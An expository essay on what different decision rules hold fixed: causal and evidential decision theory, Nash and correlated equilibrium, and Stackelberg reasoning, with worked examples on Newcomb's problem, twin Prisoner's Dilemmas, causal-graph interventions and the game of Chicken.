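# What an agent holds fixed when it chooses: causal intervention, Nash equilibrium and ratifiability compared with evidential, functional and Stackelberg reasoning

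## Choosing in a world that responds to the chooser

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Game theory studies the same question when the result also depends on other agents' choices. In both fields, an agent compares its options by supposing that it takes each one and working out what would follow. It lets some facts vary with the option and holds others fixed. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate, for example, lets the yield vary but holds the weather fixed. Deciding which facts to hold fixed is harder when someone has predicted the agent's choice or copied its way of reasoning, because facts the agent cannot causally affect may then still correlate with what it does.

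Formal rules of choice differ in what they hold fixed when an agent compares its options. Causal decision theory lets only an act's effects vary with the act. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player does as well as possible against the others' strategies, which it treats as fixed. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes that this option is its final decision. Evidential decision theory also lets facts vary when the act is only evidence for them, and functional decision theory lets everything vary that depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. A Stackelberg leader, in game theory, chooses its move expecting the other player to observe it and respond.

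### Expected utility

All these rules build on expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An act together with a state of the world fixes an outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A and states S₁ to Sₙ, exactly one of which obtains:

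EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) · U(A and Sᵢ)

The words "if A" matter because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act A. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and passing has utility 1 for her, studying and failing −8, passing without study 5, and failing without study −2. Suppose she gives passing the same probability p whether or not she studies. Studying is then worth p − 8(1 − p) and not studying 5p − 2(1 − p), so not studying is better by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4. But she believes that studying would help. If she puts the probability of passing at 0.9 with study and 0.2 without, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so studying is better. The utilities are the same in both calculations, but in the second the probability of passing depends on whether she studies.

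Nobody disputes the second calculation, since studying causes passing. The disagreement is about cases where an act is evidence of something it does not cause. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, for example, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The states in a table like the student's have to be independent of the acts, and the textbook distinguishes two readings of this requirement. Requiring probabilistic independence yields evidential decision theory, and requiring causal independence yields causal decision theory. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts the contrast into statistical notation, in which the two theories differ only in the expectation they maximize. The evidential agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the utility to expect on learning that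 the act is a. The causal agent picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the utility to expect if something from outside set the act to a.

An agent holds a fact fixed, as the term is used here, when it treats the fact as unaffected by its choice. It can do this without knowing the fact. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may think the probability of rain is 30%. If she uses 30% for both options, she holds a probability distribution fixed. She would hold a value fixed if she compared the two options assuming that it rains, or assuming that it doesn't.

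David Lewis's version of causal decision theory combines the two:

EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ and A)

Each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. Within any one term of the sum, the agent holds a value fixed, because the hypothesis is the same for every act. It also holds a distribution fixed, because the weights P(Kᵢ) are the same for every act. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes Lewis's insistence that these weights must be the agent's unconditional degrees of belief in the hypotheses, never its degrees of belief given the act. A weather forecast may still raise the 30% to 80% before the umbrella decision, but the mere supposition that she takes the umbrella must not change it.

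### A payoff with two arguments

So far the agent has chosen single acts. A policy is more general because it specifies what the agent does, or with what probability, after each possible observation. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast agents that stand outside their environment with agents that are part of it. Their example of the first kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. In their description, the agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and each action is a function of all the earlier actions, observations and rewards. That function is the agent's policy, and it affects the environment only through the actions it produces. When an agent is part of its environment, its policy can also have effects before the agent acts, because other people can inspect the policy, predict it or run a copy of it,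 and may act on what they find.

Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, proposes a compact way to write this down. Let the payoff be f(y, x). The first argument, y, is the agent's policy as it acts directly on the world. The second, x, is the same policy as others know it, predict it or react to it. There is really only one policy, so whatever happens in the end happens with y equal to x. Demski starts from Nash equilibrium, where the agent maximizes over the first argument and ignores the second, and where one therefore has to look for a fixed point, a policy that the procedure maps to itself:

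x ∈ argmax over y of f(y, x)

("Argmax" is the set of choices that maximize the quantity.) To find such a policy, the agent takes a candidate x, supposes that the world has already adjusted to it, and finds the best y under that supposition. If x is among the best answers, the search ends; otherwise the agent tries another candidate. The alternative is to maximize f(x, x) directly, so that the world's adjustment changes with each policy the agent considers.

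The difference is visible in a grid where each row is a value of y and each column is a value of x. Only the cells on the diagonal can occur. A diagonal cell is a fixed point if no other cell in its column has a higher payoff. The outright maximum is the diagonal cell with the highest payoff. Every fixed point is on the diagonal, so its payoff can't be higher than the outright maximum's, and it may well be lower.

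The same structure appears in performative prediction, the study in machine learning of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a coin. The forecaster sees a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and announces ½ + θX as the probability of heads. The true probability of heads is then ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the coin responds to the announcement. The penalty is the squared error of the forecast.

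Suppose μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1. If the forecaster treats the coin as having already adjusted to some announced value x, the best forecast is the coin's true probability, which means y = 0.2 + 0.2x. This equals x only when x = 0.25, or μ/(1 − ε) in general. The forecast is then 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Minimizing the penalty outright instead gives μ/(1 − 2ε), which is one third here. The forecast is then about 83%, but the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time. The outright optimizer knowingly accepts this error because the more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the average penalty from 0.1875 to about 0.1833.

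In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues note that one can confirm that a model is a fixed point using only the data it produces, by fitting a new model to those data and checking that it matches the original. Confirming that a model is an outright optimum also requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model, including models nobody has used. According to *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), if the environment's reaction is a best response to the model, the fixed point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and the outright optimum to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

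The second argument of f can represent an ordinary causal effect. Demski calls it the "acausal" channel because he has in mind players who know one another's strategies without the act having any effect on that knowledge. In the coin example, however, the announcement causes the change in the coin, and Perdomo and colleagues describe the shifted data as the result of an intervention on the model. A forecaster at the fixed point therefore ignores a channel that is causal in the ordinary sense. The template specifies that an agent optimizes through one argument and not the other, but it doesn't specify which facts belong in each, and causation is only one basis for deciding that.

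### Partial and full agency

Demski calls it partial agency when an agent optimizes an outcome through some of the ways its behaviour affects that outcome and ignores others. Full agency, the idealized opposite, uses all of them. In one of his main examples, a person whose beliefs disagree with the world is supposed to change the beliefs, although changing the world would remove the mismatch just as well. The forecaster who announces 75% does this, while the one who announces 83% has begun to adjust the coin to fit the forecast. Another example is a short-sighted agent, which cares only about its next reward and ignores its influence on later ones. Demski also places causal decision theory towards the partial end of the scale and evidential decision theory further from it, since the evidential agent counts more channels of influence as legitimate.

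Partial agency may not be a defect. Demski came to doubt his earlier view that any agent would tend towards full agency in the long run. For beliefs, partiality seems to be exactly what one wants, and a full agent may even need it as a component. He also suspects that ordinary learning processes produce partial agents by default. Full agency is not always well defined. For instance, an agent that values later rewards as much as earlier ones may have no definite quantity to maximize over an endless future.

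Demski opens the post by describing its contents as "very rough intuitions", and near the end he writes that the concept of partial agency "is probably confused". An agent that declines to tamper with its own reward signal is not necessarily partial, since it may care about something other than the signal. Similarly, a short-sighted agent may have an unusual preference about time rather than be failing to use a channel. Both examples show that we cannot tell whether an agent is ignoring a channel until we know what it is trying to achieve. Demski later gave a formal definition of the short-sighted case, but it does not cover everything he had grouped together. The template f(y, x) is clearer than the label because it takes the payoff as given and has a definite meaning wherever someone has specified the two arguments.

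### Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Two problems show how the rules differ. The first is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

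| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor can be right 99% of the time without any skill. If 99 of every 100 people take both boxes, a predictor that always expects two-boxing reaches that figure while getting every one-boxer wrong. Neal therefore requires the same accuracy among people who one-box as among people who two-box. He adds that nothing an agent knows about itself, including how its deliberation is going, may give it reason to expect a different accuracy in its own case. The predictor works by ordinary physical means and cannot see the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the agent has ample time to think after that. Only the money from this single occasion counts. Neal argues that a moderately accurate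 predictor is feasible today, and that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts.

For a policy that may involve chance, let y be the probability of one-boxing, and let x be the same probability as the predictor reads it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contains a formula for a predictor of this kind: with accuracy α, it expects one-boxing with probability x(2α − 1) + (1 − α). An agent certain to one-box thus meets a correct prediction with probability α, and so does an agent certain to two-box. With α = 0.99 and the amounts above, the expected payoff in dollars is

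f(y, x) = 11,000 + 980,000x − 1,000y

The last term is the visible $1,000, which the agent gives up to the extent that it one-boxes. The term in x is the value of the predictor expecting one-boxing.

The second problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Two agents in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect without communicating. They reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. Yudkowsky and Soares state the payoffs in thousands and millions of dollars, but small numbers work just as well. The table shows the row agent's payoffs.

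| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem over again, with the twin's cooperation in the place of the full box. Let y now be the agent's probability of cooperating and x the twin's, and let each toss its own coin if they leave the matter to chance. The expected payoff is

f(y, x) = 1 + 4x − y − xy

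Here too the agent directly loses points by cooperating, 2 if the twin cooperates and 1 if the twin defects, and it benefits from the twin's cooperation whatever it does. The agent's act doesn't affect the prediction in one problem or the twin's choice in the other, but x is correlated with y in both. A rule of choice must either hold x fixed while the agent compares values of y or let x vary with y. Which dependencies does each rule take into account, and on what grounds?

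## The do-operator in causal decision theory

Causal decision theory holds x fixed in both problems because the agent's act does not affect it. Applying the theory more widely requires a method for working out which facts an act would change, and by how much. One method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causal relations as graphs. His do-operator, do(A = a), stands for an intervention that sets the variable A to the value a. An older method, which philosophers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, averages over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's acts. The two methods usually give the same answer.

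### Interventions on a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The parents of a variable are the ones with arrows into it. Its descendants, or the variables causally downstream of it, are the ones that can be reached by following the arrows forwards. Each variable also has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete assignment of values:

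P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, uses an example that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. In 1959 Fisher considered the hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that a gene makes some people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. The hypothesis is false, but it makes a clear test case. Stern adds that smoking affects a person's popularity. The graph then has arrows from the gene G to smoking S, from G to cancer C, and from S to popularity L:

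P(g, s, c, l) = P(g) · P(s | g) · P(c | g) · P(l | s)

The intervention do(S = s) settles whether the person smokes by some means that has nothing to do with the gene. On the graph, one cuts every arrow into S, sets S to the chosen value and leaves every other mechanism alone. The factor P(s | g) drops out of the product:

P(g, c, l | do(S = s)) = P(g) · P(c | g) · P(l | s)

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state the general rule, whose usual name is the truncated factorization. For every assignment in which A has the value a,

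P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A = a)) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ), over every Vᵢ except A

Assignments in which A has some other value get probability zero.

Setting a variable differs from observing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers smoke but only 20% of non-carriers do. Suppose also that 10% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers develop cancer, whether or not they smoke. Four fifths of smokers are then carriers, so 8.2% of smokers develop cancer, compared with 2.8% of non-smokers. Learning that someone smokes therefore raises their probability of cancer from 5.5% to 8.2%. If one instead makes someone smoke, the probability that they carry the gene remains one half, so their probability of cancer stays at 5.5%, as it would if one made them abstain. Popularity still varies with smoking under the intervention, because the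 arrow from S to L is intact.

A randomised trial measures probabilities of this kind. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent could in principle learn them by finding similar agents who face the same decision, assigning each an act at random and recording the results. Whoever assigns the acts must be outside the system, so that a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem could not have foreseen the assignment. In such a trial, people assigned to take both boxes would find the million as often as people assigned to take one.

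### What the agent holds fixed

A causal decision theorist chooses the act d with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]

where D is the decision and obs is whatever the agent has observed. The agent treats its observations as ordinary evidence and its act as an intervention. For example, someone who takes a genetic test and learns that she carries Fisher's gene should raise her probability of cancer from 5.5% to 10%. She should then use 10% both for smoking and for not smoking.

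The agent therefore holds fixed the joint probability distribution, given its observations, of all variables not causally downstream of its act. This follows from the truncated factorization, because neither A nor any of its descendants is a parent of such a variable, so the factors for these variables stay in the product whichever act the agent considers. These variables include the causes of the act. For example, carriers of the gene smoke more often, but an agent deciding whether to smoke doesn't raise her probability of being a carrier when she supposes that she smokes. Downstream variables keep their mechanisms, but their probabilities may change because one of their inputs has changed.

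Causal decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes that depend on it, and an act can cause an outcome, in the everyday sense, that doesn't depend on it. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow discusses someone who wants a window broken when another person's rock is already flying towards it. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window, so she will have caused the breakage and be responsible for it. But the window will break whether or not she throws. Since its probability of breaking is the same either way and throwing takes effort, causal decision theory recommends that she do nothing.

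Stern notes that the graph alone does not establish causal decision theory's answer. The graph also includes the correlation between smoking and cancer, and an agent who conditioned on smoking would take that correlation into account. To exclude it, the agent has to regard its choice as an intervention. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that the real disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists is about whether to regard a choice this way. Whether an agent may do so depends partly on determinism and on which variables the graph includes.

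### Dependency hypotheses

The philosophers who first formulated causal decision theory did not use graphs. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a decision should ask, about each act, what would happen if he performed it. They took up a proposal that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. Write A □→ O for "if the agent did A, the outcome would be O". The expected utility of A is then

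EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · U(O)

Conditionals of this form have two readings. Gallow imagines an agent who faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. On one reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have expected that and she would have got the million. On the other, that box would still have been empty. Causal decision theory requires the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

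Lewis's sum over dependency hypotheses can be derived from these conditionals if each act has a definite outcome that would follow from it. A hypothesis K can then be a complete list of conditionals, one for each act. The probability of A □→ O is the total probability of the lists that contain it. Grouping the terms by list instead of by outcome gives Lewis's formula, Σ P(K) · U(K and A).

Lewis did not think there is always a fact about what outcome an act would have, so he made his hypotheses about chances. Gallow illustrates the problem this avoids. Suppose a $100 ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so buying one means losing either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, the conditionals "if I bought a ticket, the coin would land heads" and "if I bought a ticket, the coin would land tails" are both false and have probability zero. Buying a ticket then has an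 expected utility of zero and looks no worse than declining. Under Lewis's hypothesis that the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads, buying a ticket is worth −$99.50.

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid unanalysed conditionals. For him each K is a full specification of the factors that affect the result and lie outside the agent's influence. Factors that the agent may influence, C, enter in a second step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as

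EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ and A) · U(Cⱼ and Kᵢ and A)

Gallow proves that Lewis's and Skyrms's sums are equal under certain conditions. Each hypothesis, together with an act, must fix the chances of the outcomes, and the agent's credences must match those chances. Under these conditions, if the hypotheses on one list merely subdivide those on the other, the extra detail makes no difference to the sum. When the outcome of every act is also determinate, both sums reduce to the formula that Gibbard and Harper used. Armendt, who also includes a version by Howard Sobel, thinks the theories are alike in spirit but differ in philosophically significant ways. One difference is whether chances are always definite. James Joyce doubts that they are, and asks what the chance is that a child someone never had would have become a dentist.

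The older method, Skyrms's formula, agrees with graph surgery if the agent is certain of a causal graph and its mechanisms, and each K assigns values to all the variables that are not downstream of A. Intervening on A doesn't change any P(K). Each K already fixes the values of A's parents, so the agent learns nothing more about them by observing the act, and conditioning on the act within K gives the same result as intervening. The sum over K therefore equals E[U | do(A = a)]. In Fisher's example, the hypotheses are "gene" and "no gene". Averaging their cancer rates of 10% and 1% with equal weights gives 5.5% for either act, as before.

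Agents are rarely certain which causal graph is correct, so Stern lets each K consist of a graph and a set of chances that fits it. The agent performs the surgery separately on each graph it considers possible, calculates the act's utility in each, and averages the results. A graph needs to contain only the variables that matter to the decision and every common cause of any two of them. This answers Joyce's objection that no human being could think through hypotheses as detailed as Lewis's.

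The order of these steps can matter. Stern gives an example with two equally probable hypotheses about the chances of two causally unrelated events, which can be the agent's act and a state of the world. One hypothesis gives the act a 20% chance and the state a 40% chance, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The act and the state are independent under each hypothesis. But if the agent averages the chances first, the state has a probability of 56% given the act and 44% without it, because the act is evidence for the second hypothesis.

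Suppose the state adds 100 to the agent's utility and the act subtracts 5. If the agent conditions on the averaged probabilities, acting has an expected utility of 51 and not acting 44. If it evaluates the act under each hypothesis and then averages, acting has an expected utility of 45 and not acting 50. A causal decision theorist wants the second result, because the act does nothing to bring the state about. Stern presents this as an objection to Pearl's formula for expected utility, which uses the probability of each outcome given do(A = a). The objection applies if the agent conditions on its intervention as on any other event. If the graph includes the unknown chances as a common cause of the act and the state, surgery removes the arrow from them to the act, and the two methods agree.

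### The calculations for Newcomb's problem and the twins

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with a predisposition that affects both the agent's choice and the prediction. The choice and the prediction each affect the payoff. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from the predisposition. The prediction is not downstream of the choice, so the probability that the million is in the opaque box is the same for both options. Call that probability q. Then

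EU(one box) = 1,000,000q

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box for every value of q. The sum over dependency hypotheses gives the same result, because taking both yields $1,000 more whether the hypothesis is that the opaque box is full or that it is empty. Making the opaque box transparent doesn't change the recommendation either, because seeing the million only sets q to 1.

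In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the common cause is the way of reasoning that the two agents share. Intervening on one agent's choice cuts the arrow from this common cause to that choice but leaves the arrow to the twin's choice in place. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier,

EU(cooperate) = 3p

EU(defect) = 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting is ahead by 1 + p, so it is better for every value of p. In terms of f(y, x), the best y is 0 in both problems whatever x is. Twins who follow the rule therefore both defect and get 1 point each.

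Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, do the same calculation with slightly different payoffs and object to the result. If the twins are identical deterministic programs, one of them cannot cooperate while the other defects. Yet the calculation includes a 5-point payoff for defecting while the twin cooperates. The objection shows that surgery on the causal graph can separate two logically linked choices. It does not show that the graph is wrong, since neither twin physically affects the other. MacDermott and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent intervenes on a logical variable that determines both choices.

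### Credences that change during deliberation

The rule requires q to be the same for both options but doesn't determine its value. In Newcomb's problem, a sensible value depends on what the agent expects to do. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that assigns probability r to taking one box should set q to 0.01 + 0.98r.

An undecided agent with r = 0.5 gives the million a probability of 50% and expects $501,000 from taking both boxes. Once the agent is sure that it will take both, q falls to 1% and the expected payoff falls to $11,000. This is consistent with the theory, because at each moment the agent uses a single q to compare its options. As Gallow notes, Lewis wrote that his dependency hypotheses are causally independent of the act, but not necessarily probabilistically independent of it. P(K) can therefore change as the agent deliberates, even though no act influences which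 K is true.

The change doesn't affect the recommendation in Newcomb's problem or the twins' dilemma, where the same option ranks higher whatever the agent's credences are. In other problems it can reverse the recommendation. Suppose there are two closed boxes, the agent may take only one, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in whichever box it expected the agent to leave. As the agent becomes more confident that it will take the left box, it also becomes more confident that the money is in the right one, so the rule recommends the right box. If the agent then becomes confident that it will take the right box, the rule recommends the left. Each recommendation is correct for the agent's credences at that moment, but following it changes those credences. Proposed remedies, such as ratifiability, add a condition on the credences the agent has when it finally chooses.

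## Nash equilibrium and fixed opponent strategies

Causal decision theory does not specify what credences an agent should have about things it cannot influence. When one of those things is another player's choice, game theory adds the condition that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. A strategy may be pure, picking a single action, or mixed, assigning probabilities to several actions.

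### The deviation test

To check for an equilibrium, one takes a player, changes that player's strategy, holds the other players' strategies constant and sees whether the player's expected payoff rises. One does this for every player and every alternative strategy. The strategies s* are an equilibrium if no change raises the payoff of the player who makes it:

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every strategy sᵢ

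Here s₋ᵢ* stands for the strategies of everyone except i, and it is the same on both sides of the inequality. In the twins' Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium but mutual cooperation is not, even though the twins reason alike.

With two players, Nash equilibrium is the fixed-point form of f(y, x) = u(y, r(x)), where u is the agent's payoff and r(x) is the opponent's best response to x. At a fixed point, y = x maximizes f(y, x), so x is a best response to r(x). Since r(x) is also a best response to x, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent has several best responses to x, x only needs to be a best response to one of them.

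Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing would do better by turning their coin over. But John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Nash's 1951 proof constructs a rule for adjusting the players' mixed strategies. The rule increases each action's probability by the amount the player would gain by switching to that action for certain while the other players' strategies stay fixed, counting a loss as zero. It then rescales each player's probabilities so that they sum to one. Because this rule is continuous and always turns a set of mixed strategies into a set of mixed strategies, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set unchanged.

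No player can gain by deviating from that set. A player's payoff is an average over the actions the player uses, so at least one of these actions does no better than the average, and nothing is added to its probability. If anything were added to another action's probability, the rescaling would reduce the first action's probability and so change the strategies.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the payoffs below. Rowena chooses the row, Colin chooses the column, and Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

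| | Colin swerves | Colin goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Rowena goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both swerve, either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by going straight. If both go straight, either could get 2 instead of 0 by swerving. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, because neither driver can then gain by changing.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let p be Rowena's probability of swerving and q be Colin's. Her expected payoff is

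u(p, q) = 7q + (2 − 3q)p

She does best to swerve for certain if q is below 2/3 and to go straight if it is above 2/3. She is willing to mix only at q = 2/3, and the same holds for Colin. So in the mixed equilibrium each swerves with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash with probability 1/9.

They can do better if a mediator coordinates them. Suppose the mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only Rowena swerves, or only Colin swerves. The mediator then tells each driver only their own instruction. If Rowena hears "straight", she knows Colin was told to swerve, so obeying gets her 7 and disobeying gets her 6. If she hears "swerve", Colin is equally likely to have been told to swerve or go straight, so obeying gets her 4 on average and disobeying gets her 3.5. Both drivers do best to obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3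 = 5. A public coin toss between the two pure equilibria would give them only 4.5.

Aumann, who introduced this idea in 1974, defines a correlated equilibrium as a set of recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, write the condition as a set of inequalities. Let P be the probability distribution from which the mediator draws. Then for every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

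Σ P(a, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ P(a, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)

where each sum runs over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequalities, with recommendations that are independent of one another. Correlation does not rescue cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player whom the mediator tells to cooperate still gains by defecting.

A player's beliefs about the others change when she receives a recommendation, but not when she disobeys it. When Rowena hears "swerve", her probability that Colin will go straight rises from one third to one half, and she uses one half to evaluate both of her options. Ratifiability also distinguishes learning what one has decided from acting against that decision.

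### An opponent who knows the mixture

Suppose Colin knows the probability p with which Rowena swerves, but not what she will do on this occasion, and chooses his best response to p. If he swerves with probability q, his expected payoff is 7p + (2 − 3p)q, so he swerves if p is below 2/3 and goes straight if it is above. The table compares Rowena's payoff against this Colin with her payoff against a Colin who swerves with probability 2/3 whatever she does.

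| Rowena's probability of going straight | Colin's best response | Her payoff if he best-responds | Her payoff if he stays at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go straight | 2 | 4.67 |
| 0.2 | Go straight | 1.6 | 4.67 |
| 0.4 | Swerve | 6.4 | 4.67 |
| 1 | Swerve | 7 | 4.67 |

If Rowena goes straight slightly more often than one time in three, Colin will swerve every time, and her payoff will rise from 4.67 to more than 6. The deviation test at the mixed equilibrium shows zero gain from this change because it holds Colin's probability of swerving at 2/3, where all of her strategies give her the same expected payoff. *Partial Agency* mentions Chicken for this reason, as a game that a player can win by going straight more often than at equilibrium.

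If Rowena always goes straight and Colin always swerves, they are at one of the pure equilibria, so the deviation test does not rule out her best outcome. It does rule out her going straight 40% of the time when Colin always swerves, because she would get 7 instead of 6.4 by always going straight. But 6.4 is still more than she gets at the mixed equilibrium, which passes the test.

The advantage depends on one driver adjusting to the other, as when a Stackelberg leader commits first. If both go straight, each expecting the other to swerve, both get 0. The forum post *An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory* reaches a similar result in a formal model where each driver can observe whether the other's policy is always to go straight. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance will almost certainly go straight, and a causal decision theorist facing it will swerve. When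 two agents that choose their policies in advance meet, the model allows many outcomes.

### Knowledge of the other players

Aumann points out that the usual reason for Rowena to treat Colin's strategy as given looks circular. She plays her part of an equilibrium because she expects him to play his, and he plays his because he expects her to play hers. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for conditions on the players' knowledge that would break the circle. They call a player rational if her action maximizes her expected payoff given her beliefs. They first observe that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know which strategies the others have chosen, then the chosen strategies are by definition a Nash equilibrium.

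People rarely know this much, so Aumann and Brandenburger interpret mixed strategies differently. In their interpretation, each player takes a definite action rather than randomizing, and "swerve with probability 2/3" describes Rowena's uncertainty about Colin's action, which they call her conjecture. They prove that in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures.

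The proof starts with Colin, who knows that Rowena is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. Any action of hers that he considers possible must therefore be a best response to that conjecture. The same reasoning applies to every action of Colin's that Rowena considers possible, so each conjecture gives positive probability only to best responses to the other. In Chicken, the two drivers could each expect the other to swerve with probability 2/3. These beliefs form an equilibrium, but either action is a best response to them, so both drivers may still go straight and crash.

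With three or more players, the result also requires a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. The conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples adds a third player, Matt. Rowena believes that Colin and Matt will each choose either of their two actions with probability ½, but also that their choices are certain to match. One of her actions pays 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, while the other always pays 1, so she is willing to take the first. If Colin and Matt chose independently, they would match only half the time and she would do better to switch. The separate probabilities of ½ are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though all the players are rational and know that they all are.

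These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Knowing another person's conjecture is a demanding requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate it with a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers' bargaining, but they say they don't want to make too much of the example. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, proves that in some games the players cannot all know both that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will turn out correct, because the two assumptions contradict each other. The assumptions are always compatible in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

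For zero-sum games, Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, derive equilibrium from weaker assumptions. They assume that the players share a way of judging which actions are plausible. All plausible actions must be best responses to a common belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible when the players discard the implausible ones. Chicken is not zero-sum, so this result doesn't select among its equilibria.

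None of these results explains why a player should hold the others fixed while comparing actions. In Aumann and Brandenburger's definition of rationality, a player evaluates the chosen action and every alternative using the same conjecture about what the others will do. Their conditions then determine which conjectures can occur together. They include each player's action in the description of the state of the world, and they remark that a player who acted differently would be in a different state. Their definition assumes that the player's conjecture about the others would still apply in that state.

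### Simultaneous choice

A natural defence of the assumption is that the players choose simultaneously and separately, so neither can react to the other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, make it a rule of the game that each player must choose without knowing the adversary's choice. Causal decision theorists hold a prediction fixed for the same reason. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, which argues for a rival theory, traces the standard verdicts of game theory to causal decision theory, although most economics textbooks don't mention that theory.

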